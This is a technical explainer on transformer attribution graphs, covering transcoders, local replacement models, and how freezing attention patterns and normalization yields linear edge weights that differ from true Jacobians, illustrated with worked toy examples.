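# Frozen attention and local linearization in transformer attribution graphs

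## Transformers, features and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity that a person can often name, such as "the word Digital" or "about to produce something that starts with D". Each edge has a number that shows how much one piece raised or lowered another. The graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network performs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the form that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now generally uses. Other groups have since built such graphs for openly available models.

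The transformer, the network behind most language models, is nonlinear. Doubling an internal signal need not double its effect, and the effect of one signal depends on the values of the others. Yet the edges of an attribution graph are linear, so the contributions to a node add up. To make them linear, researchers run the model once on the prompt, record two sources of nonlinearity, the attention patterns and the normalization factors, and hold them constant, or "frozen", while tracing influence through the rest. A trained component called a transcoder replaces the remaining nonlinear part.

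### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. This is the starting value of a running vector at each token position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

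A layer has two parts, an attention part made of several attention heads and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $x$ is the residual stream entering the layer, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities.

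Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, which gives a list of attention scores. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the output at position $i$ is

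$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right),$$

where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula separates into two jobs. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ decides where the head looks, and they call it the QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ decides what the head copies from the places it looks at, and they call it the OV circuit. Once the pattern $A$ is given, the OV circuit is an ordinary linear map. The QK circuit is the nonlinear half, since it multiplies the residual stream at one position by the residual stream at another and then applies the softmax.

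Before an attention or MLP part reads the residual stream, the model normalizes it, rescaling the vector so that its size stays in a steady range. In the common variant called layer normalization, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (the normalization factor) and applies learned constants. Subtracting the average is linear, but the division is not, because the normalization factor depends on the whole vector. If one component grows large, the division shrinks every other component.

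The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix to get the activations of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each activation, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

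One piece of calculus recurs throughout the subject. The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and several outputs is the matrix of its partial derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ alone moves. For the function $f(x, y) = (xy,\; x + y)$ it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is $(3, 2)$ at the point $(2, 3)$ and differs at other points. The bottom row is the same everywhere because $x + y$ is linear. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the inputs gives approximately the change in the outputs. For a linear function, the result is exact for a change of any size.

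### From neurons to features

MLP neurons, the obvious units for a diagram of the model's computation, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Neurons are also seldom exactly zero, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, so an explanation based on neurons can leave out few of them. Neurons can still serve as units despite these practical difficulties. *ADAG* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and uses an automatic procedure to group and describe them.

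An earlier remedy, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that learns to reconstruct a vector of activations through a much wider middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units, called features, often match concepts that a person can recognize. However, it is hard to trace a computation through them, because a feature before an MLP influences a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with every input.

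A transcoder closes the gap by learning the MLP's job instead of copying its activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's guess at the MLP's output, and $z$ lists the activations of the features. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the true output, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features at zero. Each feature thus has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly it fires, and its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it writes to the residual stream when it does.

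To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary tokens would most activate one feature directly. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature represents European surnames, mainly Polish ones. At one layer of a model with 410 million parameters, they also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is too small to rank the two methods, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are less readable.

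The labels are still human guesses. Ameisen and colleagues studied features involved in adding two-digit numbers, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible problems. Based on example texts alone, they had labeled one feature "a sum ending in 5", but it was actually a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Labels for features related to refusal or uncertainty cannot be checked this way.

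The same group used a larger variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and every later one. They used it because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, which would otherwise appear in the graph as a long chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. On another analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this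 interaction, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute to train than per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion, though the larger run also used more features and more training text. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 in a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Many groups working on open models use per-layer transcoders.

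### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP in a model with transcoder features produces a replacement model, which is not very accurate. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, an average of 88 of which were active at each token. It reproduced the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7 percent with 30 million features. Errors of this size compound from layer to layer. The best replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80 percent confident.

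Because a replacement model may produce a different output from the original model, researchers explain a particular output with a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add an error term, a constant vector equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They then freeze every attention pattern and normalization denominator at its recorded value.

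On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly, including its logits. This match is guaranteed by construction because the error term makes up any difference, so it would hold even with a badly trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues warn that equal outputs do not guarantee equal mechanisms. Testing whether the two models work alike requires perturbing both and comparing the effects.

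The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model, and it has four types of node:

- Token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt.
- Active features, one for each feature at each position where it fires.
- Error nodes, which carry the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
- Logits, one for each likely next token.

An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength, and the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation threshold. Influence between positions travels through the OV circuits of the frozen attention heads, so a feature at "Digital" can have an edge to a feature at the end of the prompt.

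Error nodes call for particular caution when reading a graph. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one, and nobody knows what they represent. Often this is tolerable, but in one case that Ameisen and colleagues report, error nodes hide the origin of the behavior being studied. A user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. The graph contains features for refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost every node at the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal. One would expect the transcoder to reconstruct poorly on text so far from its training data.

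### An example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model cannot have memorized its initials. A special token marks capital letters, so the three letters are a single token. The graph is meant to explain what made that token likely.

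Three main paths lead to the "DAG" logit, from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that represent each word act through the OV circuits of attention heads on features at the end of the prompt, which promote the word's first letter in its position: D first, A second, G third. These letter features activate others that promote "DA" followed by any letter, or the complete "DAG", and all of them raise the logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit that pass through attention heads but no further MLP. The graph also contains features for the context, such as being inside an acronym or just after an opening N. These help to explain why the model writes initials at all and why it does not start again with N.

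The experimenters then tested the paths in the original model by reversing the sign of a group of features and watching the others. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for that word's letter. The "DA" features weakened when the experimenters reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph implies.

"National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph, partly because its initial is already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word matters mainly by shaping attention patterns, for instance by affecting which positions the heads at the end of the prompt attend to. Neither the graph nor the sign-reversal experiments could show this influence, because both freeze attention patterns at their original values. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested, and a reader who relied on the graph alone would conclude that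 the word hardly matters.

### Pruning and grouping

The three paths the researchers describe are a drastic simplification. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program prunes the graph before anyone looks at it.

The program starts by discarding signs: it replaces each edge weight by its absolute value and rescales the edges arriving at each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$ (unrelated to the attention pattern above). An entry of $A^2$ then gives the strength of all two-step paths between a pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and the sum

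$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length. The sum ends after finitely many terms, because influence only runs forward through the layers. The program ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones that together account for 80 percent of it. It then does much the same for the edges, keeping those that carry 98 percent of the remaining influence. With these settings the number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between detail and legibility.

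For another acronym prompt, they report how the graph shrinks as the node threshold falls. The table's completeness score measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

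The default setting therefore keeps the graph readable but omits a noticeable part of the explanation. Because the ranking ignores signs, it also gives a node full credit for two strong effects that cancel each other out.

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so people merge nodes with a common role into supernodes. In the acronym graph, three separate features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters on this prompt, so the published diagram shows the three as one box. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand and found no automatic method that covered all their cases. A language model can now do much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. On two-step questions about capitals, its groups included one for the intermediate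 step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated tests of interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that graphs still need condensing.

### How the method developed

Freezing attention began as a thought experiment. Elhage and colleagues proposed running a model once to collect its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns fixed instead of recomputing them. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This was exact for the models they studied, which had at most two layers, no MLPs and, in their simplified treatment, no normalization. They acknowledged that they had made much less progress on MLPs, which was the main obstacle for real language models.

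Two groups removed it in 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced features backward from a chosen feature on a given prompt, through both MLPs and attention heads. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, did something similar in GPT-2 small, combining transcoders for the MLPs with sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. They discarded the reconstruction errors as unexplainable before looking for a circuit. Afterward, they split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, a step missing from most later graphs.

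Ameisen and colleagues name these two projects as their closest predecessors. Their own version of March 2025 added the cross-layer transcoder, kept error nodes in the graph as visible sources, pruned the graph as a whole and included an interactive viewer. It was also applied to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, and a public website for making graphs of open models. The research group EleutherAI wrote its own library, and the company Goodfire built an internal one. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the website. They describe the replications as broadly successful, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. For example, when the small open model Gemma-2-2B had to name the capital of the state containing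 Dallas, its graph showed "Texas" features activating features for saying "Austin", along with shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

In 2026, researchers traced circuits in a wider range of models. Hanna and Ameisen studied five models of the Qwen-3 family, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activated features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and these features helped it choose "an" over "a". Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text. Their graphs include nodes at the positions of image tokens, which are harder to label than words because nobody can read them directly.

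In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) moved further from the original setting by building graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. They froze the same two quantities, attention and the normalization denominators, and obtained graphs in which features of the text prompt contribute to features of the image. Pruning with the same 80 and 98 percent thresholds reduced the number of nodes only about 2.4-fold and the number of edges about tenfold. They had already merged each feature's nodes across positions before pruning, and they exempted error nodes from removal. Each graph accounts for a single feature at one position and one denoising step, rather than a whole image.

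## How freezing makes a graph linear, and why the result is not a derivative

The edge weights of an attribution graph are derivatives of a simplified model, but generally not of the language model itself. An edge can therefore account exactly for what a feature did on the prompt and still mispredict the effect of even a very small change. Papers on circuit tracing often describe the weights as derivatives, and software computes them with the same tools that compute derivatives.

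### From a source feature to an edge

Suppose that feature $s$ fires in an early layer and feature $t$ reads the residual stream in a later layer, at the same position or further along the text. The source adds its decoder vector $d_s$, scaled by its activation $z_s$, to the residual stream, so its contribution is $z_s d_s$. Attention heads in the layers between copy this contribution to other positions and transform it. Because the attention weights and normalization denominators are constants, these steps only multiply by fixed numbers and matrices and add the results. A single matrix can describe them all. This matrix is the frozen map $M_{s\to t}$, and the vector that reaches the target is $z_s M_{s\to t} d_s$. The target takes the dot product of that vector with its own encoder vector $e_t$, which gives the edge weight:

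$$E_{s\to t} = z_s \; e_t^{T} M_{s\to t}\, d_s .$$

Ameisen and colleagues call everything after the activation the virtual weight. The decoder and encoder vectors are the same for every prompt, while the activation and the frozen map are specific to this one. If the two features are at the same position and only the residual connection joins them, the frozen map is the identity and the virtual weight is the dot product $e_t \cdot d_s$. Dunefsky and colleagues built their method around this case because it separates what the prompt contributes to a connection from what the trained weights determine. If the path goes through an attention head, the head's attention weight becomes a factor in the virtual weight, which then depends on the prompt too.

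A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ for each layer it writes to. Its edge adds up what it writes at every layer from its own, $\ell_s$, to the last one before the target's, $\ell_t$:

$$E_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{T} M_{\ell\to t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

The other node types need small adjustments. Token embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so their whole vector replaces $z_s d_s$. For a logit node, Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder vector with the vector that produces that token's logit, minus the average of such vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

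The frozen map contains attention heads and residual connections but no MLPs, so each edge is a direct effect, and influence that passes from $s$ through a third feature to $t$ appears as two edges in a row.

### The frozen map as a sum over paths

At each layer between source and target, a contribution can do one of two things. The residual connection can carry it forward unchanged at its own position. Or an attention head at position $i$ can pick it up from position $j$, which multiplies it by the attention weight $A^{h}_{ij}$ and by the head's OV matrix. A path is one complete sequence of such choices from the source to the target. Ameisen and colleagues show that the frozen map is the sum over all paths $p$ of the product of their steps:

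$$M_{s\to t} = \sum_{p}\ \prod_{k \in p} \pi_k, \qquad \pi_k = \begin{cases} I & \text{residual connection} \\ A^{h}_{ij}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h} & \text{attention head } h. \end{cases}$$

The fixed normalization denominators only rescale the vectors along the way, and the formula omits them.

A toy model with a one-dimensional residual stream illustrates the sum. It has two layers with one head each, and its OV matrices are the numbers 2 and 1. The source is at position 1 and the target at position 2. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4. In the second, it attends to each with weight 0.5. Position 1 can attend only to itself. Four paths lead from source to target.

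| First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Head copies from position 1 to 2 | Residual connection | 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Head copies from position 1 to 2 | Head at position 2 reads its own position | 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Residual connection | Head copies from position 1 to 2 | 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Head at position 1 reads its own position | Head copies from position 1 to 2 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 |

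The frozen map is their sum, 3.3. If the source has activation 3 and decoder 1, and the target has encoder 0.5, the edge weight is 3 × 0.5 × 3.3 = 4.95. Suppose that on another prompt the second head gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The frozen map rises to 4.02 and the edge weight to 6.03, although the features and their activations are the same. The edge weight reflects the new pattern but does not explain why the pattern changed.

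A real model has too many paths to list. Ten layers with 12 heads each allow more than 100 billion sequences of heads and residual connections, before counting the choice of positions. Researchers instead compute the sum over paths with a backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives in neural network training. It starts at an output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time toward the input. A stop-gradient ("detach" in PyTorch) makes the backward pass treat a chosen quantity as a constant. With stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs, the backward pass multiplies by exactly the constants that make up $M$.

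Hanna and Ameisen start this pass with the target's encoder vector. At each earlier location, they take the dot product of the vector that arrives there and the source's output. One pass yields every edge into one target, so the number of passes grows with the number of targets. When they limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, attribution took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Older methods set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model each time.

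### Why the incoming edges add up

The residual stream at the target is a sum of earlier contributions, each carried forward by the frozen map. The target reads that sum with a dot product, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The feature's preactivation $h_t$, its value before the activation function, is therefore

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} E_{s\to t},$$

where $b_t$ collects the constants, such as the target's own encoder bias and the transcoders' decoder biases as they arrive at the target. Strictly speaking, a linear function plus a constant is affine. Mazur and colleagues write out this version for their image generator, in which text and image have separate residual streams that exchange information through attention, and they gather all the constants into one "effective bias". Ameisen and colleagues print the equation without a bias and with the virtual weights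 in place of the edge weights. Their definitions require the edge weights, since a source that fires twice as strongly contributes twice as much.

If the toy edge of 4.95 is joined by edges of −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, the preactivation is 2.45, and a ReLU feature fires at that value. If the sum were negative, the feature would stay at zero, and we could still use the edges to explain why. The edges and bias add up only to the preactivation, because the activation function is still nonlinear. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and outputs zero below it.

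The paper on the *circuit-tracer* library describes freezing as conditioning on the nonlinear quantities, and Hanna and Ameisen likewise call their edge weights exact, given the attention patterns and normalization denominators. This condition matters when someone changes the model. Removing an edge's source lowers $h_t$ by exactly the edge's weight if the attention patterns, the denominators and all other features stay the same. The graph includes edges through which other features respond to the change, but none for the response of the attention patterns or denominators.

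### Two meanings of "local linearization"

Yang and colleagues define the virtual weight as "the local derivative" of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation, and write that freezing makes the model locally linear around the input. Their full definition includes the stop-gradients, so it is correct for the frozen model. But in ordinary calculus, a local linearization is the tangent to a function at a point, and the frozen map is generally not tangent to the language model.

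To compare the two, write a model, or any part of one, as

$$y = f(x) = A(x)\,x,$$

a matrix times the input, where the entries of the matrix depend on the input as well. (For an attention head, $A(x)$ consists of the attention weights and the OV matrix together.) At the operating point $x^*$, the input on which the model ran, freezing replaces $A(x)$ with the constant matrix $A(x^*)$. Multiplying by $x^*$ then returns exactly $f(x^*)$.

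Now let the input change by $\delta$. The true change in the output has two parts:

$$f(x^*+\delta) - f(x^*) = A(x^*)\,\delta + \big[A(x^*+\delta) - A(x^*)\big]\,(x^*+\delta).$$

The first part is the effect of the new input under the old matrix. The second is the effect of the change in the matrix, and the frozen map omits all of it. The true Jacobian $J$ includes it to first order. If $A'(x^*)[\delta]$ denotes the rate at which the matrix changes in the direction $\delta$, the product rule gives

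$$J(x^*)\,\delta = A(x^*)\,\delta + \big(A'(x^*)[\delta]\big)\,x^*.$$

The extra term is proportional to $\delta$, so for small changes, the frozen map's error shrinks in proportion to the change. If the change is ten times smaller, the error is also about ten times smaller and remains the same fraction of the true effect. The tangent $f(x^*) + J(x^*)\,\delta$ has an error of order $\delta^2$, so the same reduction makes its error about a hundred times smaller.

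The Jacobian has a shortcoming of its own. If one multiplies it by the input, the result is

$$J(x^*)\,x^* = f(x^*) + \big(A'(x^*)[x^*]\big)\,x^*,$$

which in general isn't the output. The tangent passes through the right value only because the formula adds $f(x^*)$ as a separate constant, and that constant belongs to no particular input. An attribution method that has to divide the whole output among the inputs cannot use it directly.

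For the function $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, freezing the first factor gives the linear map $3x$. This map returns the correct value, 9, but its slope of 3 is half the true slope of 6. Multiplying the true slope by the input gives 18, twice the output. At $x = 3.1$, the function equals 9.61, the frozen map gives 9.3, and the tangent line at $x = 3$ gives 9.6.

Freezing takes a partial derivative, but the model's behavior depends on the total derivative. Let $F(x, \alpha)$ be the output for input $x$ and attention pattern $\alpha$, treated as independent variables. The frozen map is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ alone. In the model, $\alpha$ is a function of $x$, so the chain rule adds a term for the effect of $x$ through $\alpha$. The same applies to the normalization denominators.

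The two linearizations coincide when the matrix stays constant near the operating point. In a network made only of ReLU layers without biases, the matrix changes only when a neuron switches on or off, so the frozen map and the Jacobian are identical between switches. A transformer's matrix does not stay constant, because the softmax and the normalization denominator respond to arbitrarily small changes in the input.

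### An attention head with two keys

A head that attends to two positions is enough to show how the predictions come apart. Let key 1 have attention score $2a$ and value $a$, and let key 2 have score 2 and value −1. The number $a$ could be the strength of a feature at the first position that affects both how much attention the position draws and what the head copies from it. The attention weight on key 1 and the output are

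$$p = \frac{e^{2a}}{e^{2a}+e^{2}}, \qquad y = p\,a + (1-p)\,(-1).$$

At $a = 1$ the two scores are equal, so $p = 0.5$ and the output is 0.

Freezing the pattern gives the line $0.5a - 0.5$, with a slope of 0.5. The true slope also includes the effect of $a$ on the attention weight. At $a = 1$ the weight rises at a rate of $2p(1-p) = 0.5$, and each unit of weight moved from a value of −1 to a value of 1 adds 2 to the output. This contributes 1.0, so the true slope is 1.5. The frozen map omits the two thirds of the first-order effect of $a$ that passes through the QK circuit.

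| $a$ | True output | Frozen map | Tangent (true Jacobian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.881 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.01505 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1.1 | 0.155 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.642 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rows for 1.01 and 1.1 show how each map's error scales with the change in $a$. When the change shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the frozen map's error falls roughly tenfold, from about 0.105 to 0.010, while the tangent's error falls roughly a hundredfold, from about 0.0047 to 0.00005. However small the change, the frozen map captures only about a third of the effect.

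The comparison is less one-sided for large changes. At $a = 2$, the tangent misses by 0.142 and the frozen map by 1.142. At $a = 0$, which amounts to removing (ablating) the feature, the frozen map is closer, missing by 0.381 against 0.619 for the tangent. This is because the true output levels off near −1 as the head shifts its attention to key 2, while the tangent keeps falling at a slope of 1.5. Ablation is a common way to test a graph, and for a change that large, the correct slope at the starting point does not guarantee the better prediction.

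In both directions, the frozen map's error equals the effect of the change in attention weight. When $a$ drops to 0, the weight on key 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.119. With the new values of 0 at key 1 and −1 at key 2, this change in weight lowers the output by 0.381. The remaining 0.5 of the drop comes from the change in the copied value.

### Freezing assigns credit

Multiplying the true Jacobian by the inputs also gives the wrong total in this example. Treat the two values, $a$ and −1, as the inputs. The first has slope 1.5 and contributes 1.5, and the second has slope 0.5 and contributes −0.5. These sum to 1, but the head's output is 0. The frozen map gives contributions of 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to the correct output. This is an advantage for a diagram whose edges are supposed to add up, but it results from a choice about how to assign credit among the inputs.

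Suppose an attention weight $u = 0.5$ multiplies a value $v = 4$, giving an output of 2. Several rules seem reasonable for dividing credit for that output between $u$ and $v$.

| Rule | Credit to weight $u$ | Credit to value $v$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weight | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Freeze the value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Give each factor half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True derivative times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |

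The first three rules all reproduce the output. A frozen factor receives no attribution, however important it is, because the calculation treats it as fixed. Attribution graphs follow the first rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which fixes attention in the same way, states that this is a modeling assumption about the question, not a theorem about the query and key paths. Its question is "given the realized attention policy, through which Value routes does relevance flow?"

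Much of the research on such rules concerns layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output score backward through a network and divide it among the inputs of each layer. One version for transformers holds the attention weights constant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that no relevance then reaches the weights, so the method needs no rule for the softmax. A later version, AttnLRP, assigns half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, and must pass the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. One justification is that a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. For example, two scores of 0 produce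 weights of 0.5 each. Part of the output then cannot be attributed to any input and acts as a bias.

*RelP* (2025) treats attention weights as constants but splits the credit equally in an MLP's multiplicative gates, where one signal scales another, to avoid the double counting in the last row of the table. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that each of RelP's replacement rules preserves the forward value and changes only the gradient. Agreement with the model's output therefore cannot show which rule is right.

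The true derivative is not always the better guide to large interventions, and *RelP* was proposed as a more faithful alternative to ordinary gradients. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) discuss one possible reason in *Matryoshka attribution*. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change in the scores hardly moves the pattern, so the derivative through the softmax is close to zero, even though a large change could still redirect the head. They describe a method called GIM that compensates by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, with a temperature of 2. They also constructed a variant of *RelP* that restores the ordinary derivative through queries and keys, and they note that its contributions no longer add up to the output.

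The same problem of division arises in MLPs. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each hidden state into components, such as one per input token, and sends them forward separately with the attention weights and MLP neuron activations fixed. It divides a neuron's output among the components by applying a softmax to their contributions to the neuron's input, so the parts still add up exactly to the original hidden state. Suppose one component contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1, so the neuron fires at 2. Freezing the neuron in its "on" state credits them with 3 and −1, while the softmax rule credits them with about 1.96 and 0.04. Both pairs sum to 2, but the second component lowers the neuron's output under the first rule and slightly raises it under the second.

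Both rules are exact, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Hong and colleagues gave language models questions accompanied by misinformation and masked the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthful statements. On one set of factual questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 10 to 43 percent, compared with 26 percent for an earlier masking method. The earlier method did better with two Qwen2 models on another benchmark. These results suggest that a frozen decomposition can find influential tokens, but they don't show that any one way of dividing credit is correct.

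### Golden's detached Jacobian

Freezing can turn an entire language model into a set of matrices. Golden (2025) did this in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* without transcoders, using only stop-gradients in the original network. Golden detached the denominator in each normalization, the softmax output in each attention head, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. In the Llama 3 models, for example, the MLP multiplies a nonlinear signal $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ by a linear one, $Zx$. Golden froze the first and let the derivative pass through the second, whereas *RelP* would divide the credit between them. These models have no biases in their linear layers, so no constants are left over.

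The derivative of the output with respect to the input embeddings is then what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. It consists of one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each input token, and the output embedding, from which the model predicts the next token, is

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\; x_i^* .$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Golden tested models from six families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The final version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports an error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if rounding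 is its only source. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, did not come close to reproducing the output.

The small error confirms that the algebra and the code are correct. It is much weaker evidence that the matrices describe how the model works, because any function has a matrix that reproduces its value at one nonzero input. For an arbitrary $f$, take

$$A(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^{T}}{x^{T}x}.$$

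Multiplying this matrix by $x$ returns $f(x)$ exactly, even if $f$ is a lookup table of random answers. The matrix also has rank one, meaning that its output can vary along only one direction. A matrix can therefore have low rank and reconstruct the output exactly without giving any insight into the mechanism. Golden found that the detached Jacobians were close to rank one. Over 100 short phrases, the Jacobian for the first token had an average stable rank (an estimate of how many directions a matrix effectively uses) of 1.01 in a Qwen 3 model and 1.06 in a Llama 3 model.

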